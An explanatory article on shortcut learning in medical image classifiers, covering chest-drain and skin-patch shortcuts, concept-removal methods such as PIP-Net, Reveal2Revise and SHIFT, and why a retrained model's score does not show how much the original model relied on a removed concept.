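# Removing spurious concepts and retraining: what it shows about a model's reliance, and how external datasets test generalisation

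## How medical image classifiers learn shortcuts

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Its developers gather images that already carry a label, usually from a radiologist's report or a laboratory result, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels, so nobody has to write down the diagnostic rules. The method works well on many tasks, but it has a well-documented weakness called shortcut learning. The program can come to depend on something that accompanies the disease in the collected images but is of no use for diagnosing a new patient, such as the equipment doctors use to treat the disease.

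One common repair starts with a list of the concepts that the classifier uses. A concept is any property of an image that people can name, such as a drainage tube, a ruler or the make of the scanner. An expert marks a concept as spurious if its association with the diagnosis should not hold in the classifier's intended task and setting. The developers remove the spurious concepts, retrain the classifier and report the new score. That score alone does not prove that the first classifier depended on a removed concept, or that the concept has no causal role in the disease.

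Calling a concept "causal" can mean three things here. It can mean that the trained model uses the concept, so that its output would change if only the concept changed. It can also mean that the concept helps a learner predict the labels in this dataset, or that it is causally linked to the disease in patients. A concept can be causal in one sense but not another. For example, a collapsed lung is the reason a patient has a chest drain, so the drain is causally linked to the disease, and it may well help a learner on a dataset full of treated patients. A given classifier might still not use it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, urged developers to work out how their images and labels are causally related, because choices about data collection and training depend on that relationship.

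### Training on labelled images

*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes the usual development cycle. Developers split their labelled images into training, validation and test sets. They fit a model to the training set, check it on the validation set, change the data or the model, and repeat until the result is good enough. Then they report a score on the test set. A test set is internal if its images come from the same source as the training images, and it is usually a random share of one collection.

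The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each training image, the network assigns a probability p to the correct label, and the training algorithm computes a penalty called the loss. A common loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss over the training images, and repeats this many thousands of times.

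Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same training loss, even if one responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and the other to a plastic tube. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives only pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, and it often relies on the water in the background.

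The survey gives several explanations for why models so often learn the unintended cue even though the intended one is also in the images. Training tends to settle on whichever cue is easier to learn. The intended features may also be noisier than the unintended one, which makes the shortcut the better predictor within the dataset. And a very large network can memorise the few training images where the shortcut fails, so it can remove the remaining loss without learning to recognise the disease.

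A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails where the model is meant to work. According to the survey, some of these correlations exist in the world, such as those between birds and their habitats, while others arise only from how the dataset was assembled. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as typical sources in medicine. In the paper's experiments, how much a model relied on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut and the diagnosis were correlated in the training data.

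A classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that score below it. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

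### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Hospitals also X-ray patients who already have a drain, and those images are also labelled "pneumothorax".

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) without a chest drain were very common among the missed cases. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did.

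The AUC was 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases, close to the published figure for this kind of network, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. A simple automatic method, clustering the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, also revealed the pattern. In the low-error cluster, 84% of the images had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster.

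The network did best on the patients who needed it least. A doctor has already found and treated a pneumothorax that has a drain, and it is usually benign by then, whereas an untreated one can kill. A hospital or regulator that looked only at the 0.87 figure would not have known that the network did worse on untreated cases.

The gap makes it likely that the network used the drain, but it does not establish that the drain caused the gap, because the two groups of patients may differ in other ways. An untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more reliable where there was a drain. They did not erase the drain from any image while leaving the rest unchanged.

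*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) strengthened the evidence by examining a known difference in how well pneumothorax classifiers perform on men and women. Chest drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The performance difference was statistically significant when drains were distributed as they naturally occur, but not after the researchers balanced the data for drains. They concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the difference.

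Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a correlation between chest drains and pneumothorax into their training data: 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. A standard network then scored an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease agreed, but 0.226 on images where every pneumothorax lacked a drain and every chest without pneumothorax had one. Guessing would give 0.5, so in this second group the network usually rated a chest with only a drain as more likely to have pneumothorax than a chest that actually had it.

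The network had nonetheless learned something about the lungs. Kina and Petersen left it unchanged and rescaled its output scores separately for images with and without drains, to correct for the two groups' different disease rates in training. The AUC rose to 0.73 on the disagreeing images and fell to 0.73 on the agreeing ones. The network therefore encoded information about the disease, even though its original output mostly followed the drain. A network can encode a concept without relying on it much, where reliance is the degree to which the output changes when the concept changes and all else, including the weights, stays fixed. Much of the difficulty in judging a concept removal comes from this difference between encoding and reliance.

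### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The skin-lesion case is a cleaner experiment because the researchers changed the images. The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration is a widely used public source of photographs for training skin cancer classifiers. Some photographs show an elliptical coloured patch, used as a colour calibration chart, next to the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones, so a patch always indicated a benign lesion in this dataset.

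They trained a standard network on a random 80% of the images and kept the rest for testing. Then they altered the test images in two ways while keeping the network's weights fixed, so any change in its output had to come from the change in the image.

To remove a patch, the researchers masked it and used a second network, trained only on images without patches, to fill the masked area with plausible skin, a technique called inpainting. They widened the masks slightly because a leftover rim of coloured pixels might have led the network to paint the patch back in. As a control, they inpainted random ellipses in images without patches, and the classifier's output barely changed for most of them.

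Each patch was cut from a benign image and pasted into a malignant one. Discarding the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion left 361 of 492.

The table gives the results for this original classifier and for a second one, which they trained after inpainting the patches in the training images as well. Both use a threshold of 0.4 on the predicted probability of cancer.

| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
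|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| Full test set | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, with their patches | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same images, patches removed | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, as photographed | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same images, patches inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Removing the patch pushed the original classifier's output towards "malignant" for 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.27 on average, and 21.1% of them crossed the threshold. Most did not, so the network could often recognise a benign lesion without the patch. Inserting a patch beside malignant lesions was far more harmful. It changed the classification of 69.5% of the malignant images from correct to "benign", and the classifier caught fewer than one cancer in five.

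To check whether the pasted patches had caused the large drops simply by hiding something important, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas with skin instead. The large drops did not occur, so the patch itself was responsible. For the original classifier, this is about as direct a test as one can get of whether a trained model uses a concept.

The retrained classifier's results are harder to interpret. Removing coloured patches hardly affected it, as one would hope, but inserting them still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that its output is unreliable on images with patches because its training images no longer contained any. On the full test set, the two classifiers performed similarly.

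### Why internal test scores hide the problem

Either of these classifiers would have got a respectable score in a normal evaluation, and a simple example from Kooi shows why. Suppose that in some collection, every patient with disease 1 was scanned on a machine from manufacturer A, and every patient with disease 2 on one from manufacturer B. The two makes of machine produce visibly different images, for example in average brightness. Telling the machines apart is much easier than telling the diseases apart, and it is enough for a perfect score on the training images. It is also enough for a perfect score on an internal test set, because a random share of the collection has the same pairing of disease and machine. If half the patients with each disease were instead scanned on A and half on B, accuracy would fall to 50%, which is no better than chance.

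The classifier's accuracy is 50% because it is right about the half of patients whose combination of disease and machine matches the training data and wrong about the other half. Worst-group accuracy is reported because an average hides this difference. It is the lowest accuracy in any group when the cases are divided by label and concept. In this example there are four groups, and the worst-group accuracy is zero.

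An average can hide less extreme cases just as easily. Kooi also imagines a test set with 90% of its images from manufacturer A and 10% from B, and a model whose sensitivity is 100% on A's images and 50% on B's. Overall sensitivity is 95%, but at a hospital with the opposite mix of machines it would be 55%.

The skin data show the same effect. The original classifier's specificity was 0.750 on the full test set but 0.537 on the test images without patches. Nauta and colleagues thought that patches might occur more often beside plainly benign lesions, which could explain part of the difference. The specificity after patch removal was 0.788, still well above 0.537, which is consistent with this explanation. No internal test could have revealed the worst failure, because the archive contained no malignant lesion with a patch. The classifier's accuracy on such images could be measured only after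 the researchers made some themselves.

A model's score can fail to reveal shortcut learning even on a good test set. *Mask of Truth* compared AUCs after covering different regions of medical images. The comparison gave strong evidence of shortcut learning for chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the AUCs showed no sign of it, and only other kinds of analysis revealed the problem.

### How common shortcuts are now

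No one can put a reliable figure on this, because most developers do not look. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that the majority of machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language and was in fact reading people's faces.)

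Newer and larger models still learn shortcuts. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on medical images paired with text. Five of the six detected pneumothorax better when the positive cases had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team could also predict patients' sex and age from the models' internal representations, but noted that this does not show the models use such information for diagnosis. Kina and Petersen call shortcut learning widespread and see no reason why large pretrained models should be exempt, since a classifier built on one will tend to use any cue that is visible in the image and correlates with the label.

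Public datasets also continue to supply new cues. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the popular collections of brain-tumour scans, on which published accuracies routinely exceed 98%. They trained a small model on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959, about as well as some standard image networks. The collection merges several sources with different shares of tumours, so whatever identifies the source also predicts the diagnosis. Image networks never receive the file properties, so the result does not prove that the published networks relied on cues to the source, but it does make their high scores weak evidence that they recognise tumours. Similarly, in mammography, *Label leakage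 through file headers* (2026) reports that in one public dataset the prefix of the patient's identification number alone predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.7753.

The size of the effect varies a good deal, and some recent results are mild. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the fixed internal features of MedCLIP, one of the six models in the 2025 comparison. On the same X-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner's team had used, they found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than 0.94 against 0.77. Their drain labels were unreliable, though. Another network had labelled the images without pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked five of the images, three labelled "no drain" clearly showed one.

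## How a concept is found, judged spurious, removed and retrained away

The usual way to repair a shortcut is to find the concepts, judge them, remove the spurious ones and retrain the network. Retraining is optional and may change all of the network's weights or only some.

### Finding the concepts

This step turns a network and a set of example inputs into a list of internal units, each with material that lets a person work out what it stands for. The simplest unit is a neuron, one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each input. Neurons often make poor concepts, because several neurons may respond to the same concept and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*). Researchers have four main alternatives to single neurons.

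The developers of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of named concepts, such as "chest drain", and label the training images for each one. The network predicts a score for every concept, and a final layer computes the diagnosis from those scores. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes the need for concept labels as the main limitation of this design, and notes that some newer versions generate the list of concepts automatically.

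A prototype network needs only the ordinary diagnostic labels for training. It learns a set of prototypes, each of which responds to a certain kind of small image patch, and its final layer adds up the evidence from the prototypes present in an image. People look at the patches that activate a prototype to find out what it stands for.

Researchers can find a concept's direction even in a network that was not designed to be interpretable. For each image, the numbers in one layer form a list z, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers collect images with and without the concept and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is used as the concept's direction, and the dot product z·v scores how strongly an image shows the concept. The accuracy of these scores depends heavily on the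 layer. When Pahde's team used them to pick out chest X-rays with a pacemaker, the AUC was 0.98 in a late layer of one network and 0.70 in an early layer.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming a concept in advance. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the numbers in a layer as a sum:

z = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction, usually called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is for this input. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time, and people can often recognise what those few have in common. In the autoencoders that Marks's team trained for the text experiment described below, the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and the judge would never see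 a concept carried by the error.

### Judging, removing and retraining

The judge receives the list of units with their names, image patches or text passages, and marks some of the units as spurious. The judge may be a doctor, one of the developers or, more recently, a language model.

How the developer removes a marked concept depends on its form. In a concept bottleneck or a prototype network, deleting the unit or setting its outgoing weights to zero is enough to disconnect it. A sparse-autoencoder feature can be set to zero, or to its average value, whenever the network runs. The developer can also edit the images themselves, as in the 2021 skin-cancer experiment that painted over the coloured patches. For a direction v of length 1, the standard operation is a projection:

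z' = z − (z·v)v

The dot product z·v measures how far z extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. Because v·v = 1, the new score is z'·v = z·v − (z·v)(v·v) = 0. For example, if z = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then z' = (0, 4). Every image then has the same score on the concept, so the later layers cannot use v to tell images apart. Some versions instead set every image's score to the average for images without the concept, because a score of zero may be unlike anything the network produced in training.

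The projection removes only one direction, but a concept may occupy more than one. It also removes part of any other concept whose direction is not at right angles to v. Suppose the disease lies along u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection leaves only (0, 0.8), so the disease signal loses a fifth of its length. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". Their example is a melanoma classifier in which a lesion's colour patterns may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

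The last step is retraining, for which the developer has the edited model and usually the original training data. Retraining only the last layer takes little compute and leaves the internal representation unchanged. Retraining the whole network lets the representation change too, and the network may relearn the removed concept in another form unless something prevents it. A developer can also skip retraining and use the edited model as it is. Retraining is the main part of some methods, such as CBDebug, which retrains a concept bottleneck model after an expert has deleted concepts from it.

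### Disabling prototypes in skin and bone images

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed PIP-Net, a prototype network, because a single prototype in earlier networks could stand for several different things in the real world. PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without labels, then uses labels to learn how much each prototype should count towards each class. Most of these final-layer weights are zero and none are negative, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. If an image contains no relevant prototype, every class scores zero and the model gives no answer.

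Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net on photographs of skin lesions, a public set of bone X-rays, and two sets of X-rays from a Dutch hospital, one of hips and one of ankles. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% on the ankles to 94.1% on the skin lesions. The skin photographs came from the archive in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions.

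The skin model had 119 prototypes with a non-zero weight. The team counted a prototype as related to the coloured patches if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped a patch, and 43 did. They set the weights of all 43 to zero without retraining the model. The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly.

| Test images | Original | Patch prototypes disabled |
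|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, as photographed | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The recovery from 9.1% to 65.7% must come from disabling the prototypes, because nothing else in the model changed. The model also still classified the benign images correctly, although the average number of prototypes contributing to each decision fell from 13.6 to 2.6. It had evidently learned other signs of a benign lesion. After the edit, pasted-in patches lowered PIP-Net's performance by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 33 for the retrained classifier in the 2021 experiment. But the two networks had different designs, so the comparison does not establish that disabling a concept works better than retraining without it.

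Removing prototypes worked less well on the hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to one view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Immobility is strongly associated with a broken hip. When the researchers disabled the prototypes for this view, the model returned zero for about half of the images taken that way, because it had been relying on the type of X-ray alone. The researchers suggested partial retraining as a next step but did not try it.

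PIP-Net does not always train successfully. When *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested it on chest X-rays with 14 labels, PIP-Net produced meaningful predictions for only two labels, "no finding" and "support devices".

### Removing planted artefacts with Reveal2Revise

Reveal2Revise works on ordinary networks. Its users look for suspicious behaviour, represent the suspected concept as a direction or a neuron, correct the model, and test it again. Pahde and colleagues extended the method to reduce manual labelling. They calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each classification and grouped images with similar contributions. A person then inspected the groups that stood apart. Among the images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, one such group consisted of photographs containing a ruler.

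The researchers can fit a first direction from a few flagged images, rank the remaining images by their score on it, and check the highest-scoring ones by eye. This finds images that contain the artefact but lack the label for it, so they correct the labels and fit the direction again.

To measure whether the corrections worked, the team planted artefacts in the training data, each in a single class. They added a black circle, like the rim of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma photographs in a collection of 25,331 skin images. In a set of 28,878 chest X-rays, they brightened 10% of those that showed an enlarged heart. They then tested each model on clean images and on images from all classes with the artefact added.

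The table compares two corrections with a baseline that had the same kind of fine-tuning (a short round of further training) but no correction. One correction is the projection, with no retraining. The other fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty in the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ(g·v)²

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. The product g·v is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the concept's direction v, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that change.

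| Network | Correction | Skin, clean | Skin, with circle | Chest, clean | Chest, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| ResNet50 | Projection | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| ResNet50 | Penalty | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| VGG16 | None | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| VGG16 | Projection | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| VGG16 | Penalty | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
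| Vision transformer | None | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Vision transformer | Projection | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer | Penalty | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

On ResNet50 and VGG16, two older image networks, the penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy while barely reducing accuracy on clean images. The baseline rules out further training alone as the explanation. Projection also helped on images with artefacts, but it halved VGG16's accuracy on clean skin photographs. A variant that applied the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact seemed to be present, avoided nearly all of this loss. Its accuracy was 0.84 on clean skin images and 0.59 on those with the circle.

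Neither correction helped the vision transformer much. After fine-tuning with the penalty, its measured sensitivity to the circle's direction fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but its accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. Either the fitted direction missed part of the circle's effect inside the network, or the sensitivity measure, which is based on small steps, misses the effect of adding a whole circle. In both cases, a model can become insensitive to the fitted direction and still fail on images with the circle.

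### Removing gender from a text classifier with SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that removes features of a sparse autoencoder. They tested it on a linear classifier built on the internal representation of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

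SHIFT begins by measuring how much each feature matters to the trained classifier. Let m(x) be the classifier's loss, −log p, on a biography x. The effect of a feature a is:

effect = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

The expression "do(a = 0)" means setting the feature to zero and running the rest of the calculation as usual. Doing this for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They identified 67 features with a substantial effect.

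For each feature, the researchers then read the text passages that activated it most strongly and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased biographies.

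| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

All figures are percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column gives the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 means the answers carry no information about gender. The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender. Removing the features raised worst-group accuracy by 51.6 points, and retraining added another 13. The final result is close to that of training on balanced data, which SHIFT does not need.

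The task is easier than it looks, though, because removing features that respond only to particular tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "she" or "his", achieves most of the improvement. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment while removing features from only some parts of the language model. One part was the embedding, which converts each token into numbers before the model takes account of the surrounding text, so features there can respond only to individual tokens. Removing gender features from the embedding alone raised accuracy from 59% to 86%, compared with 88% when the researchers also removed them from the later layers. Removing them from the later layers alone also worked, raising accuracy to 84%.

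If the gender signal sits largely in single words, a developer could probably get much of the same benefit without an autoencoder, by deleting pronouns and titles from the biographies before training. Deleting "she" leaves the account of someone's nursing career intact. Many shortcuts in medical images are harder to separate from the evidence a doctor would use. A difference in brightness between scanners affects the whole image, and the colour of the skin can blend into the colour of the lesion. Success on Bias in Bios is weak evidence that SHIFT could handle cases like these.

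The scores also depend on the tool that finds the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used a more specialised autoencoder on the same task and reported a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, against 76.0% for a general one. However, it used the balanced data to help choose which features to remove, so the improvement may not come entirely from the autoencoder. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new method on the same dataset with a much larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, and again compared removal alone with removal followed by retraining of the linear classifier.

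### How much the judge can tell

All these methods depend on someone correctly recognising what a unit responds to, and the examples they look at can be misleading. The examples usually show where the unit is most active, which may not be typical of how the classifier uses it. Marks and colleagues read passages from a general collection of text, not from the biographies, so a feature that seemed to represent one thing in web pages could do something else in a description of a nurse's career.

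Even when the images are clear, a doctor may be unsure whether a concept is spurious. In the hip model, the prototype that counted most towards a fracture consistently appeared at the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, although the break was often slightly lower. The team, advised by a trauma surgeon, thought the prototype might be detecting arthritis and bone loss, both plausible signs of a fragile hip, but could not rule out a shortcut. In the ankle model, a prototype that seemed to represent casts and splints also responded to soft tissue in a few images. Pahde's team had a different problem with the brightened X-rays, because it was not obvious that the images shown for the relevant neurons had brightness in common.

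Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars, and the model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. This extreme case shows that a prototype network can classify well even when a person can learn almost nothing from its displayed examples about what it is doing. Because the manipulation was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often displayed examples mislead people in ordinary use.

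Using a language model to judge features takes less human work but is somewhat less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five text passages and five promoted words for each feature, and asked it to rate from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept. It tended to give a 0 to related features, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and used the disagreements to improve the instructions. Agreement with the human labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means that they agree 72% of the time.

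Even a perfect judge would determine only whether gender should influence a guess about someone's profession. The answer is the same for every classifier, but how much each one relies on gender varies. Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on the same kind of biased biographies using two language models. On balanced data, the Pythia-70M classifier's answers matched gender 77% of the time and profession 72%. The figures for the larger Gemma-2-2B were 64% and 86%, and its match with gender fell below 55%, close to chance, with a different training setting. A judge would rightly mark gender as spurious in all these cases, so the mark would not distinguish the classifier that relied on gender from the one that hardly used it.

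In SHIFT, the effects that researchers estimate before anyone reads an example show which features the model relies on. The judge then decides which of the influential features to remove, and human judges did this well. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data, overall accuracy was the same as with the human choices, at 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the human choices.

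### The conclusion usually drawn from a better score

When the score improves after removal and retraining, developers often conclude that the first model relied on the removed concept and that the concept was spurious. Although this compares two different models, there is a serious argument for the conclusion.

Suppose a radiologist marks the chest drain as spurious before anyone has seen a test result. The developers remove it, retrain on the same X-rays with the same labels and settings, and test both models on the same new patients. The retrained model scores higher, and the gain is largest for patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain, where a model that depended on drains would have failed. The only planned difference between the two runs was whether the model could use the drain. The rest of the image must contain enough information for the higher score, and the first model had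 access to all of it. Since the drain is the only thing the developers removed, it must have kept the first model from using that information. On this reasoning, the first model relied on the drain, the radiologist was right to call it spurious, and the retrained model does better because it now relies on the disease.

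## What the score of a retrained model measures

This argument wrongly uses the second model's score to draw a conclusion about the first model. The retrained score measures how well the developers' training procedure does on these X-rays without the drain. That is a different quantity from how much the first model used the drain, and either one can be large while the other is zero.

### Reliance and value to a learner

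The reliance of a trained model f on a concept C is the rise in its error when C changes and the weights stay fixed:

reliance = error of f with C shuffled − error of f with C intact

Shuffling a concept gives each image the concept's value from another image chosen at random. The concept is then as common as before but carries no information about the diagnosis. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use "model reliance" to mean how much shuffling increases a model's error. They usually state it as the error after shuffling divided by the error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error.

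The value of a concept to a learner compares two models:

value = error of a model trained without C − error of a model trained with C

The learner here is the whole training procedure, including the type of network and its settings. Statisticians call this comparison leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input variable. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) describes it for any prediction method. The analyst fits a model, deletes one variable, refits to the same cases, and compares the two models' errors on new cases.

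Fisher and colleagues point out that the result depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either model relies on the variable. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a fitting algorithm, though they may have little else in common. According to *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016), a procedure that selects its own variables can select quite different ones once one variable is missing.

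Retraining from scratch estimates how much the concept helps a model learn the task. The new weights start as random numbers, and their final values depend on the images, the labels and the removal. The old weights affect the result only if the developers studied the first model to decide what to remove. If two first models have the same score and the developers remove the same concept, the expected change in score after retraining is the same for both, even if only one of them used the concept.

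A hospital deciding whether to pay for an extra measurement needs to know its value to a learner, whereas a hospital about to use f on patients needs to know what f relies on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the same distinction between two methods of dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One method gives some credit to inputs that the model does not use but that correlate with ones it does, even though changing those inputs has no effect on the prediction. The other credits only the inputs the model uses. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a borrower will default. Changing the inputs that the second method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much more than changing those that the first ranked highest.

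### A worked example with a drain and a lung sign

Suppose half the patients in a dataset have a collapsed lung. A lung sign L, such as a visible lung edge, is present in 90% of the patients with the disease and absent in 90% of those without it. The same is true of a drain D. L and D are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

One model uses only D and another uses only L, so each is right 90% of the time. A third model uses both signs and guesses when they disagree. Both signs are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of patients and both are wrong in 1%. They disagree in the other 18%, where a guess is right half the time, so the third model's accuracy is also 81% + 9% = 90%.

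If the developers remove D and retrain, the new model can use only L and scores 90%, whichever model they started with. If they instead shuffle D without retraining, D matches the diagnosis only half the time, so the D-only model falls to 50% and the L-only model stays at 90%. For the model that uses both, the two signs are both right in 45% of patients and disagree in 50%. The model is right in half of those disagreements, so it scores 45% + 25% = 70%.

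| First model | Accuracy | Accuracy with D shuffled | Reliance on D | Accuracy after removing D and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 90% |
| L only | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 90% |

The last column cannot distinguish a model that depended entirely on the drain from one that ignored it.

Measured as a ratio of errors, reliance on the drain is 5 for the D-only model, 1 for the L-only model and 3 for the model that uses both. Fisher and colleagues call the models whose error is close to the best a "Rashomon set", and the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within that set its "model class reliance". Here the range is 1 to 5, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy how much it relies on the drain. If the lowest reliance were well above 1, every accurate model would rely on the drain, and we could conclude that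 f does too without testing it.

The tie in the last column comes partly from using accuracy as the score. A model with access to both signs can be confident when they agree and unsure when they disagree, which lowers the average loss −log p. With ideal probabilities, this loss is 0.18 for a model that uses both signs and 0.33 for one that uses L alone, so removing the drain would make the score visibly worse. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for the best possible models under this loss, the LOCO value differs from zero exactly when the label still depends on the variable given all the others, which is a property of the data. Even this finer score would miss the D-only model, whose loss is 0.33 both before the removal and after retraining.

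### When a copy of the drain remains

Suppose a clip P fastens the drain to the skin and appears in exactly the same images as the drain. The expert deletes the drain from the list of concepts but overlooks the clip. P is a proxy, a remaining feature that carries much of the removed concept's information.

The new model can learn from L or from P, and either gives 90% accuracy. If it learns from P, shuffling D no longer affects it, so by that test the repair has worked, but shuffling P would lower its accuracy to 50%. The model would still be using signs of treatment as a shortcut. In a clinic where nobody has been treated yet, there are no drains or clips, so it would call every patient healthy.

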